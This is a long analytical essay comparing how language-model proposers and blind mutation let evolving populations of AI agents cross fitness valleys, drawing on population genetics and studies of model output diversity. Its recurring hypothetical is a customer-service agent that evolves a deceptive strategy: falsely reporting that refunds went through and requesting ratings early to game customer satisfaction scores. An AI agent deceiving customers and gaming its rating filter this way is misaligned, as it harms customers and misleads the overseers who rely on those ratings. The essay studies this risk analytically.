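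The model can shorten the wait even if it rarely writes both changes together. If it does so once in 1,000 tries and makes 100 tries per generation, the combination appears about once every ten generations. A tenth of those appearances lead to a takeover, so the average wait is about 100 generations, which is 500,000 times shorter than the wait for blind variation. The two waits would be equal if the model succeeded about twice per billion tries.

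The fixation formula still applies to the finished strategy. A successful copy needs about 300 more generations to spread through a population of 10,000, which is longer than a planning proposer takes to find the strategy.

The comparison depends heavily on the mutation rate μ, because the tunnelling rate grows with its square. If each blind change arose once in 10,000 copies instead of once in a million, the wait under blind mutation would fall from 50 million generations to 5,000, and the model would be only 50 times faster. Errors in bacterial genes are rare, but nobody knows how often an agent's prompt or notes change by accident.

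*Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (Bovier, Coquille and Smadi, 2018) analyses how the mutation rate affects valley crossing in large populations. If mutation is frequent enough that some individuals carry every required change almost from the start, the number of steps hardly matters, and the crossing time grows only with the logarithm of the population size. For two changes and 10,000 individuals, each change would need to arise in about 1% of copies. A blind process that produced two particular changes this often would probably also produce many harmful ones.

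Bovier and colleagues show that when mutation is rarer, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. The population looks stable for a long time while it repeatedly produces intermediates that die out, and the crossing is quick when it comes. If the average wait is 50 million generations, a crossing can come sooner, but the chance of one in any given 100 generations is about two in a million, however long the population has already waited.

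Part of the model's advantage comes from making changes together, which blind variation can sometimes do too. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* finds that tumours adapt substantially faster by tunnelling when mutations come in bursts. Suppose that 1% of copies have an error rate 100 times the average and the other 99% have almost no errors. The average error rate is still one in a million, but both changes now occur in the same copying event 100 times as often. That alone produces a crossing about every 10 million generations, which removes only a small part of the gap between blind variation and the model.

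Other features of real populations also change the blind rate. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, point out that recombination can bring the necessary mutations together from different individuals, but can also break up a combination that works. Both effects can occur in a program-evolution loop that merges two parents. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* describes simulations in which genetically identical individuals differ in fitness for several generations at a time, which weakens selection against the intermediates and speeds up valley crossing. Similarly, a deployed agent might keep a harmful change for longer if it happens to serve easy-going customers and its copies inherit those customers.

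### Longer strategies

When the intermediate steps are harmful, Weissman and colleagues find that each extra step multiplies the chance of success by μ/δ. In the worked example, μ/δ is 1 in 50,000, so a strategy of three changes takes 2.5 trillion generations.

Longer strategies are harder for a language model too. A pessimistic assumption is that the model has to get each change right independently. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 for two changes then implies about a 3% chance for each, and every extra change makes the wait about 32 times longer. The table gives the average wait in generations under this assumption, for a population of 10,000 in which the changes have to arise in a fixed order and the model makes 100 tries per generation.

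| Changes needed | Blind, each intermediate 5% worse | Blind, neutral intermediates | Planning proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 220,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 2.5 trillion | 1.2 million | 3,200 |
| 4 | 125 quadrillion | 2.2 million | 100,000 |

When the intermediates are harmful, the proposer's lead grows about 1,600-fold with each extra change. If the model's success rate stayed at 1 in 1,000 regardless of the strategy's length, the lead would grow 50,000-fold with each extra change.

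The neutral column supports the argument much less. In a population of this size, genetic drift fixes the early neutral changes one after another at a rate of μ, so each extra step adds about a million generations instead of multiplying the total. By the fourth change, the planning proposer is only about 22 times faster. Neutral steps are also a small obstacle in larger populations, but for a different reason. Weissman and colleagues calculate that the probability of success for a three-step path is lower than for a two-step path by a factor of only (μ/s)^(1/4), or about one-fifteenth with these numbers. The case for an enormous advantage therefore depends on the intermediate steps appreciably reducing fitness. If half of a deceptive strategy makes no difference to an agent's ratings, blind variation can accumulate the parts fairly easily.

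Small populations are another exception. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2009) studies populations that fix one change at a time as they cross a valley where all the intermediates are equally bad. Only the step down into the valley is slow. After that, everyone has the same low fitness, so a further change that leaves fitness at that level is neutral. With 20 individuals and the mutation rate and fitness values of the worked example, a crossing that needs two changes takes about 3 million generations, and one that needs three takes about 4 million. The paper leaves out mutations that undo earlier ones, which would slow the process. Even so, a population of 20 could cross this valley sooner than one of 10,000. A fleet of agents can have an effective population size far below its head count, so the trillions in the table are not a safe general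 estimate for blind variation.

Blind variation is also faster when the changes can occur in any order. K changes can arise in K! orders, and Weissman and colleagues show that the rates for these orders add up if all the intermediates are harmful. For the two changes to the customer-service agent, this halves the wait to 25 million generations. For four changes, it divides the wait by 24, which still leaves about 5 quadrillion generations. If the intermediates are neutral, the speedup is at most a factor of K(K − 1), because the different orders share most of their lucky lineages.

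### When an easier improvement is available

A population rarely faces only a valley. In Ochs and Desai's model, it can either cross a valley or take a simple "uphill" change that helps immediately but by a smaller amount, s_u. The two are mutually exclusive because individuals that combine them do badly. Ochs and Desai ask how often the population ends up with the better, two-step solution.

Medium-sized populations are the most likely to adopt an easy improvement instead of a two-change strategy whose intermediate is harmful. In a small population, genetic drift can fix the harmful intermediate before the easy improvement takes over. As the population grows, drift becomes very unlikely to do this, and the easy improvement spreads more reliably. In an extremely large population, so many individuals carry the intermediate at any moment that one of them may gain the second change before the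 easy improvement has finished spreading.

Ochs and Desai's formulas apply to the worked example if it also includes an easy improvement with s_u = 0.01 that arises at the same mutation rate. With 20 individuals, the population crosses the valley about 15% of the time. With 10,000, it does so about once in 10,000 times, because a successful copy of the easy improvement arises every 5,000 generations, while crossing the valley takes 50 million. The two outcomes become equally likely only at a population of nearly 400 million. They find that this population size is roughly proportional to 1/μ², and that each extra step in the valley multiplies it by about 1/μ.

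A planning proposer can be as greedy as a blind one and fall into the same trap, because a language model that can find a difficult strategy will probably find an easy improvement more often. If the model wrote the two-step strategy once in 1,000 tries and the easy improvement arose only by blind error, the strategy would come first about 98% of the time. But if the model also wrote the easy improvement in a tenth of its tries, the easy improvement would come first about 95% of the time.

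Once the easy improvement is in place, blind variation is stuck, because it would have to undo that change and then cross the valley. A language model can remove the old change and write the two new ones in a single revision. The whole strategy still has an advantage of about 4% over the easy improvement, so at the same success rate the wait is about 125 generations.

### Prediction in place of selection

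The post *Optimisation* gives a more general version of this argument. It distinguishes two processes that can make something good at achieving an outcome. In selective optimisation, variation and selection keep whatever happened to work, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. In predictive optimisation, predictions about how to achieve the outcome guide the behaviour, as when a hacker finds a way into a secure system. According to the post, people who mistake selection for prediction tend to see intentions where there are none, and to expect the results to work in new situations when they often do not.

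The distinction between selection and prediction explains why a fitness valley can stop one process and not the other, though the post does not discuss fitness valleys. Selection acts on what each variant does now, so it does not preserve a change that would only be useful later. A planner can use prediction to compare complete plans. For example, a programmer who changes how a program saves its files will usually change how it loads them before running it again, because either edit alone would break the program.

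The line between prediction and selection is not sharp. According to the post, many cases are mixtures, and every predictive optimiser came out of a selective process. Readers suggest in the comments that prediction is often a kind of internal selection, in which a person or program considers several options and rejects most of them. On that view, the model does test the intermediates, but it uses its own estimate of their value rather than the filter's. A bad intermediate can pass this test because the model also estimates the value of the finished combination.

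The model may not need to consider alternatives. *Selection vs Control*, an earlier post by Demski, notes that a guided missile can track its target using a simple model of the world without searching through possible plans, since explicit formulas may be enough. A language model could similarly write two matching edits together because programmers in its training data usually made them together. That would cross the fitness valley just as well, as long as the pair is familiar.

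A separate argument concerns the speed of each generation. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, argues that advanced AI satisfies the conditions for evolution by natural selection, and that the intensity of this evolution depends on the amount of competition and variation, both of which he expects to be high. He also expects fast adaptation, with new versions appearing "on a second-by-second basis". (Whether selection would then favour selfish AI is disputed. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes a reply to Hendrycks that doubts it where intelligent planning is involved, and introduces a new paper on the subject by Eörs Szathmáry and two co-authors.)

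Faster generations also help blind variation. If a firm replaces its agents every week, 50 million generations take nearly a million years. At one generation per second, they take about 19 months. If Hendrycks is right about the pace, even blind variation could cross a two-step valley within the working life of a system.

For longer strategies, faster generations are a poor substitute for planning. At one generation per second, blind variation would take about 79,000 years to find a strategy that requires three changes with harmful intermediates, while the planning proposer in the table would need less than an hour. Generations probably also couldn't be that short if human customers do the filtering. An agent has to finish some conversations before anyone can rate it, and noisier ratings mean each generation needs more conversations. One-second generations are more plausible where a computer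 does the scoring.

### What the proposer has to know

The most important objection is that planning requires knowledge of what the filter rewards. *Optimisation* includes this condition when it describes predictive optimisers as achieving their goals "within some world model", and if that model is wrong, the plans will be wrong too. A language model without knowledge of how the firm chooses which agents to copy has no particular reason to combine a false refund message with an early rating request. The figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the language model has enough of this knowledge.

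Suppose the model has no information about the ratings but can list 1,000 plausible changes to an agent, including both parts of the strategy. The list contains about 500,000 pairs. If each try puts a random pair into one agent, the right pair comes up about once in 500,000 tries, and the average wait rises from 100 generations to 50,000. This is still 1,000 times faster than the blind process in the worked example, because the model makes both changes at once and tries only plausible ones. With a list of about 32,000 changes, there are about 500 million pairs, and the model is no faster than the blind process.

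It can also be worse than that. If one of the two changes is not on the list, perhaps because it looks pointless or harmful, the model will never write the pair. Blind variation has no such gaps, since every change that copying errors can produce has some chance of arising. Directed variation is faster where the proposer's expectations are roughly right, and can be slower than blind variation where they are wrong. (Theorems about search with guided proposals state this dependence on prior knowledge more exactly.)

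Those who expect planning to win reply that a language model can usually infer from feedback what the filter selects for. A program-evolution loop typically gives the model the parent's score, and often a history of earlier edits. A bacterium's DNA-copying machinery has far less information about the virus that will kill the cell.

In a fitness valley, however, scores can be misleading. If the firm tries the false refund message in some agents and the early rating request in others, both sets of ratings fall. A model that sees only these results will stop proposing either change, because each one lowered ratings. Collecting the scores is also slow. If an agent normally satisfies 90% of its customers, it takes about 400 conversations with each version to tell a 5% relative drop from noise. Testing all 500,000 pairs this way would take about 200 million conversations.

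Written feedback is more useful than scores because it can explain why a change failed. If customers complain the next day that the agent told them their refund had gone through when it had not, their comments show that they believed the message at first. A model can conclude from a handful of such complaints that asking for a rating earlier would have caught them in a better mood. It could not infer this from the scores for the two changes tested separately.

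The other source of knowledge is the training data, which contains a great deal about customer surveys, including when people answer them and how businesses manipulate them. A language model may therefore predict how the filter works without any feedback. This is most convincing when people have often written about similar filters, such as ratings, sales figures and software tests, and much less so when the filter is of a new kind or rewards something its owners did not intend and have not noticed.

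Experiments with language models as mutation operators are needed to measure how large this advantage is in practice. In the worked example, the model has to find the combination only a few times per billion tries to match blind variation. It would have to succeed much more often if accidental changes were common or the intermediates were nearly neutral.

If neither feedback nor training data reveals what the filter rewards, the proposer has to experiment. It can't work through the intermediate steps in its reasoning alone, but has to submit them to the filter like any other variant, and most of them will fail. Unlike blind variation, though, a language model with a record of past attempts can retry a change that scored badly in combination with something else, even after the last agent that carried it is gone.

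## The case that language-model proposals are too alike

The estimate that a planning proposer finds a two-change strategy in about 100 generations assumes that its 100 tries per generation are independent. People who doubt that directed variation can change a population much reply that language models mostly repeat themselves, so 100 tries include fewer than 100 different proposals.

### What repetition costs

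Suppose each of 100 proposals has a 1% chance of success. If the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If all 100 are the same proposal, the chance is still 1%. Repeating a proposal gives a good variant more chances to spread, but doesn't help find one.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the results of any two proposals have correlation ρ, then n proposals carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

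n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 proposals and a correlation of 0.1, n_eff is about 10. Making more proposals would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

Survey statisticians use this formula for averages, where it is exact. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so n_eff is the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average.

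A search needs one success, not a precise average, so the formula is only a guide. With 100 proposals, a 1% success rate and ρ = 0.1, it gives about nine independent proposals and therefore about a 9% chance of success. The true chance depends on why the proposals are correlated:

- The model repeats a single proposal throughout one run in ten, and its proposals are independent in the other nine. The chance of success is 57%.
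- The model solves about one problem in eleven, with an 11% chance per try, and can never solve the others. The chance of success is 9%.

Both cases have the same average success rate and the same correlation. Occasional repetition wastes some tries, but a blind spot keeps the model from finding the answer however many tries it gets.

The same distinction applies to the customer-service agents. If all 100 tries in a generation were identical but the idea changed each generation, the average wait for the two-change strategy would rise from 100 generations to about 1,000, still far less than the 50 million needed with blind variation. If the model made the same wrong proposal in every generation, the strategy would never appear.

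Correlations between language models can be well above 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if the votes had been independent. The models were judging rather than proposing, so the result applies most directly to a deployment filter that uses a panel of models to score each version.

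*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random errors from shared ones in rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to one question scattered almost independently around its average. But the average errors of different models correlated at about 0.65 across questions, after adjustments for extreme values. Averaging more samples from one model would therefore remove the scatter but leave an error that other models mostly share.

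### Three hundred mutations without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested whether a language model keeps producing new programs when it repeatedly mutates its own output. They used no selection, so any loss of variety had to come from the mutations.

The programs were short sets of instructions for moving an agent around a grid, such as "turn left if there is a wall ahead; otherwise move forward." At each step, the language model received the current program, a list of permitted commands and an instruction to mutate the program. If the result broke the programming language's rules, the model got an error message and tried again. Every valid program became the parent of the next, and each chain ran for 300 accepted mutations.

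Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct program structures, which they called skeletons. A skeleton keeps a program's loops, branches and sequences but replaces details with general labels, so changing "turn left" to "turn right" produces a new program with the same skeleton.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the mutation instruction and three starting programs, giving 150 chains. The baseline, a standard genetic programming method that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, visited about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain. The median language-model chain visited about 10 structures, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. In those chains, more than 93% of mutations led to a structure that had already appeared. Most chains found little new after the first 50 to 100 steps.

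A second experiment ran 30 chains for each of four wordings, all from the same starting program. The table compares the averages with the baseline from the main experiment.

| Source of mutations | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of program parts | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
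| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Many chains fell into short cycles, often of two steps. The model is given only the current program, so if its most likely change to program A gives program B, and its most likely change to B gives A, the chain goes back and forth between them. One chain that Gurkan and colleagues illustrate spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Structures repeated even more, because under two of the wordings nearly every cycle consisted of a mutation that left the structure unchanged.

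Some of this repetition may come from the model following instructions. Many of the 50 wordings ask for small or slight changes, and a model that follows them will usually leave a program's structure alone. But that doesn't explain why the same complete programs recurred. For example, a program with ten details and three options for each would have 59,049 versions, and a random change to one detail would undo the previous change only one time in 20. A random process making such small changes would rarely revisit a program in 300 steps, but the chains under the three less exploratory wordings produced only about 50 different programs each.

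### Working edits and repeated edits

Brownlee, Callan and colleagues found a similar problem in older experiments on ordinary software, reported in *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (2025). Genetic improvement is an automated search for edits that improve existing software, for instance by making it faster. The study used five Java projects and three models available in early 2024. The most capable of these was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

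For each project, the researchers generated 1,000 random edits with each combination of model and prompt, and another 1,000 conventional edits, which copy, delete, replace or swap statements without regard to what the code does. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 produced an average of 783 edits that compiled and 774 that passed the project's tests. About 12% of the conventional edits passed.

GPT-3.5 also produced far more duplicate edits. Depending on the project and prompt, 3% to 79% of its edits were unique, often less than half, compared with 78% to 94% of conventional edits. The two weaker models, Mistral and TinyDolphin, produced fewer duplicates, but their edits passed the tests less often, at 31% and 7%. Brownlee and colleagues counted two edits as the same only if their text was identical, so some of the unique edits may have differed only in a comment.

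Language-model edits sometimes kept their advantage despite the repetition. Of 1,000 conventional edits, about 120 work, and perhaps 100 of those are distinct. If GPT-3.5's working edits were as repetitive as its other edits, it would produce about 100 distinct working edits per 1,000 if 13% of its edits were unique, nearly 400 if 50% were, and only about 23 if 3% were. In a simple search for faster code, a language-model edit gave the largest improvement on all five projects, though generating the edits took longer.

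### Similarity within and between models

Researchers have measured the sameness of language-model output mostly in open-ended writing. The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 questions that had more than one right answer. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the average similarity between one model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. This suggests that combining models may add less variety than the number of models implies.

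Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. All same-question pairs taken together exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison implied. Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

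The reply also shows how concentrated answers can be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, while the rest included many rarer comparisons. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found the same pattern in 1.1 million poems by 16 models, which relied on a few stock words and rhymes but had a "long tail" of other possibilities. For search, rare answers are better than missing ones, since enough sampling will eventually produce them.

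Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of content and form to compare models released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Models differed most in wording, layout and how answers open and close, but they continued to converge in overall meaning. That convergence matters for a search, which usually needs different ideas more than different layouts.

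Two studies examine tasks closer to what a proposer does. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared research hypotheses from 12 models and found that hypotheses from different models were nearly as similar as hypotheses from the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. If the same is true of proposals, using a stronger proposer could raise the success rate per try, but switching models could be less likely to help with the remaining failures.

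### Where the sameness comes from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Base models, which have only been pretrained, usually give more varied output, so many researchers blame the later training for the lack of variety.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the later training mostly reveals preferences the model already has. They gave a base model about 1,000 examples of following instructions, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics to teach it the format. The model then favoured particular comparisons for four of five new topics, although none of those comparisons had appeared in the examples. Adding one example of a favourite comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one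 implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model adopted an implausible metaphor about time only after seeing five to seven copies of it.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) attribute the loss of diversity more to the later training data. They used 15 tasks to test the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published versions from every stage of training. One line of models learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, and that stage removed 62% of the diversity in meaning. A line that then trained on examples from a wider range of sources had lost 38% at the same stage. After all stages, both had kept a little over a third of the base model's diversity. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where a model gets rewards for good answers, kept 93%.

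The two accounts are compatible if pretraining creates the preferences and later training determines how strongly they dominate. Their practical implications differ, though. If the problem were only in the later training data, developers could reduce it by using more varied examples, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that this would be enough.

Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from narrowing among correct answers, which accounted for 38% of the total loss on a set of short Python tasks and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A search loses little when a proposer stops writing programs that fail, unless those programs would have led to better ones.

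### How far the mutation chains generalise

Defenders of directed variation have several replies to the mutation-chain results, one of which is that the right wording can avoid the repetition. The request for "exploratory modifications" consistently produced about 140 structures per chain across 30 chains, nearly the same as the random baseline. But effective wordings are hard to identify in advance. Only a few of the 50 tested sustained much exploration, and instructions that looked almost equivalent gave very different results.

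Variety also depends on the model. Gurkan and colleagues tested seven models with the four wordings in the table. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, visited up to 225 structures, well above the random baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs and one structure. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. This evidence is thin because the researchers ran only one chain for each model and wording.

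Most of the seven models were small or inexpensive, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that repetition is worse in smaller models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 was more repetitive than the other six, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The studies of writing also don't support a simple prediction that newer models will be more varied.

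A more basic objection is that the study measured the structure of programs, not their behaviour. An agent that turns left at every wall and one that turns right may fare very differently, but their programs have the same structure. Conversely, random replacement can produce new structures that don't change what the agent does. One of the study's own starting programs checks for a wall on the right, then moves forward whether or not there is one. The baseline's 143 structures probably include many differences like this that don't affect behaviour, so the gap in useful variety may be smaller than the gap in structures.

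Selection was also absent. In a program-evolution loop, each improvement gives the model a new starting point, which could break a two-step cycle. But selection might not break the cycle, because a filter that keeps only improvements returns the model to the same parent after every failure, and the model may then repeat that failure. Gurkan and colleagues leave the effect of selection open.

Finally, repetitive proposals may still outperform blind changes for a while if each proposal is more likely to work. Suppose that each blind change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, while a language model makes the same proposal every time, and that proposal has a 5% chance. The blind process needs about 500 tries to reach a 5% chance of success. After 10,000 tries its chance is 63%, while the language model's is still 5%. Sameness therefore matters most in long runs, when the obvious ideas have already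 failed.

### Keeping a population varied

Designers of program-evolution systems have long treated lost variety as a practical problem, which they address mainly with archives, separate subpopulations and novelty filters. There is also a proof that diversity can be necessary for guided search.

An archive keeps some programs that are not the best overall. In a common design called MAP-Elites, the system divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best program found in each, so a mediocre program with unusual behaviour can survive and become a parent. But more variety is not always better. *LEVI* (2026) compared three ways of building an archive for two scheduling problems, and the most varied archive held many low-scoring programs. The full system had less variety but higher scores.

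The evidence on how many separate subpopulations, or islands, to use is mixed. *AdaEvolve* (2026) compared two fixed islands with five. Two islands did better at packing circles into a square, and five did better on average at a signal-processing task, where results varied a lot between runs. Islands also help less if they contain the same ideas. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) managed its islands by comparing what algorithms do when they run, which kept them more distinct than FunSearch's method did.

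Donaghy and Rastogi tested whether subpopulations help when they all use the same proposer. In *DEI* (2026), language models wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another in a simulated computer's memory. Every condition had about the same total number of model calls. A single population filled 63.0% of the archive's cells, and four subpopulations using the same model filled 59.0%. Four subpopulations with a different model in each filled 80.6%. (The paper also reports higher total quality for the mixed group, but one of its figure captions contradicts this.)

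This result suggests that separation alone does little to help a model propose what it would otherwise miss, but that a second model may propose some of it. It also limits what we can conclude from the similarity studies, because four models whose essays look alike may still write usefully different programs, at least in this one game.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses a novelty filter to reject programs that are too similar to existing ones. The filter compares the embedding of each new program with those of the other programs on its island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model checks whether the new program is meaningfully different. On the circle-packing task, rejecting near-duplicates gave substantially better results than accepting everything, and adding the language model's check to the similarity score helped only a little. But when the system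 started from strong solutions to programming contests, its improvements mostly stayed close to those solutions.

New candidates can pass a novelty filter without making the population more spread out. *QD-Rec* (2026) evolved recommendations and used a language model to check each one for novelty. The archive kept growing, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries filled gaps in the region the archive already covered.

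Rewording the prompt takes fewer resources than any of these, and it changes what the model proposes in the first place. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for writing metaphors, and all five increased diversity as measured by embeddings. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance.

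Archives, islands and filters can only work with the proposals a model generates. If the model produces an unfamiliar approach once in 1,000 proposals, a perfect novelty filter avoids testing the other 999, but the model still has to generate them. If the model never produces that approach, the population needs another source of variants, such as a different model or some blind mutation.

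## Whether evolutionary theory already covers non-random variation

If a population can adopt only the variants a language model writes, the model has some influence over where evolution goes. Population genetics may not allow for this. On one view, directed variation only changes the theory's inputs, such as how often each variant arises, and the equations stay the same. On another, the theory no longer holds, because many of its main results assume that selection alone gives evolution its direction. Biologists have had the same debate about biases in mutation, and researchers who study human culture have had it about people, who rarely pass on exactly what they learned.

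### Mutation as a weak pressure

Fisher and Haldane argued that mutation is too rare to steer a population against selection. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, calls this the "opposing pressures" argument. In this argument, mutation is a force that slowly converts one variant into another. Suppose a habit lowers an agent's copying rate by 5% (s), and errors add it to one copy in a million (μ). In a large population, selection removes the habit as fast as errors add it once its frequency reaches μ/s, or one agent in 50,000. Even if the habit had no effect on copying rate, errors would take about 700,000 generations to spread it to half the population.

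Stoltzfus replies that the argument holds only if every variant that matters is already present. Otherwise the population has to wait for one to arise, and it may adopt the first good one that does. The split between arriving and spreading then gives the relative odds of two improvements, i and j:

R_i / R_j = (μ_i / μ_j) × (P_i / P_j)

Here R is the rate of takeovers, μ is the chance that a copy produces the improvement, and P is its chance of fixation. Suppose that improvement A has an advantage of 2% and improvement B has one of 5%, but A arises ten times as often. In a large population P is about 2s, where s is the advantage, so R for A is 10 × 0.4 = 4 times R for B. A therefore takes over first four times out of five, although B is better. Selection still favours both A and B over what was there before, and mutation only affects which of them selection can act on first.

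Mutation bias influences adaptation most when new variants are rare. In *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023) describe simulations that score this influence from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means a mutation that arises twice as often accounts for twice as many adaptations. The score was about 1 when the mutation supply, Nμ, was 0.0001, and most of its fall toward 0 came as Nμ rose from 0.01 to 1. When the supply is high, all the helpful variants are present together and the fittest one outcompetes the rest.

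A proposer's bias probably matters in a program-evolution loop, even though Nμ is close to the population size and these simulations suggest that bias should hardly matter at such high values. The simulations had a limited number of possible changes, and Cano and colleagues show that bias stays influential at any mutation supply when the possibilities are unlimited. Programs and prompts are much closer to the unlimited case. Nμ also counts all new variants together, so a particular change can be rare even when Nμ is high. A loop that makes 100 revisions per generation takes about 10,000 generations to produce a change that the model writes once in a million tries.

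The older argument that mutation is powerless also fails for such a loop, because the same calculation gives a different result when the mutation rate is higher. If a language model adds the harmful habit to 2% of the copies it rewrites and never removes it, selection and rewriting balance when 40% of agents have the habit. At a rate of 5% or more, every agent ends up with it.

### Adaptations that follow the mutation rate

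The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only the mutation bias. Cano and colleagues describe one with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same change to a single gene more than 95% of the time, while the other used changes in several genes. The experimenters traced the difference to a hotspot, a place in the DNA where a particular error is unusually likely. The first strain stopped relying on that change when they removed the hotspot without altering the protein, and the second strain began relying on it when they added the hotspot.

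Less extreme biases matter too. In another experiment that Cano and colleagues review, 284 cultures of a related bacterium evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin through 35 different mutations. The known mutation rates, available for 11 of these, differed 30-fold, whereas the expected chances of fixation differed only about twofold. The two most frequent mutations had middling fitness.

Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, looked for the same pattern in adaptations that had occurred more than once, both in laboratories and in nature. They compared two kinds of mutation. A transition swaps a DNA letter for the one that resembles it chemically, and a transversion swaps it for either of the other two. There are twice as many possible transversions, but transitions arise more often than that ratio would predict. If this bias had no influence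 on adaptation, there should be about one transition for every two transversions. They counted 304 transitions and 83 transversions in the laboratory cases, and 132 transitions and 99 transversions in the natural ones.

Cano and colleagues report that fitness measurements show almost no difference between transitions and transversions among the fittest mutations, which is evidence against the idea that transitions are common among adaptations because they help more often. A more serious limit is that nearly all the evidence concerns single changes to DNA, so we can infer little from it about complex traits such as behaviour.

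A strong bias makes evolution easier to predict. If ten improvements are equally likely, two separate populations adopt the same one 10% of the time. If one improvement has a 70% chance and the other nine share the rest equally, they match 50% of the time. But the predictable outcome may not be a good one. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* finds that a hotspot can speed up adaptation but also mask fitter alternatives, and that the fittest route depends heavily on the environment.

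None of these biases depends on whether a variant is beneficial. In the equation, variation is directed when variants with a high chance of fixation, P, also tend to arise at a high rate, μ. The equation accepts any values of μ and P, so it covers this case without modification, but it does not explain why μ and P would be correlated.

### Using up one kind of improvement

*Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) shows that the share of mutations that are beneficial, which theorists often treat as fixed, can depend on the mutation bias. About 54% of single-letter mutations in ordinary *E. coli* are transitions, compared with 33% if all changes were equally likely. Sane and colleagues deleted DNA repair genes to make six strains with different biases. In four strains the original bias was stronger, with 89% to 97% transitions.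 In the other two it was reversed, with 91% and 98% transversions. They then collected about 100 single mutations from each strain, under conditions that kept selection weak, and measured how each mutation affected growth in two media.

The share of helpful mutations was about 2.5 to 12 times as high in the strains that reversed the bias as in those that reinforced it. Sane and colleagues' explanation is that transitions had occurred more often in the bacterium's ancestors, which had therefore already acquired many of the helpful ones, while many helpful transversions had not yet occurred.

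Suppose a proposer can make 1,000 edits of type A and 1,000 of type B, and 50 of each type would help. It strongly prefers type A, and has already used 40 of the helpful A edits and 5 of the helpful B edits. If 90% of its new edits are still type A, about 1.4% of all its new edits will help. If it switches to 90% type B, about 4.2% will. The rate rises because more of the helpful B edits remain unused, even though the proposer is no better at predicting which edits will help.

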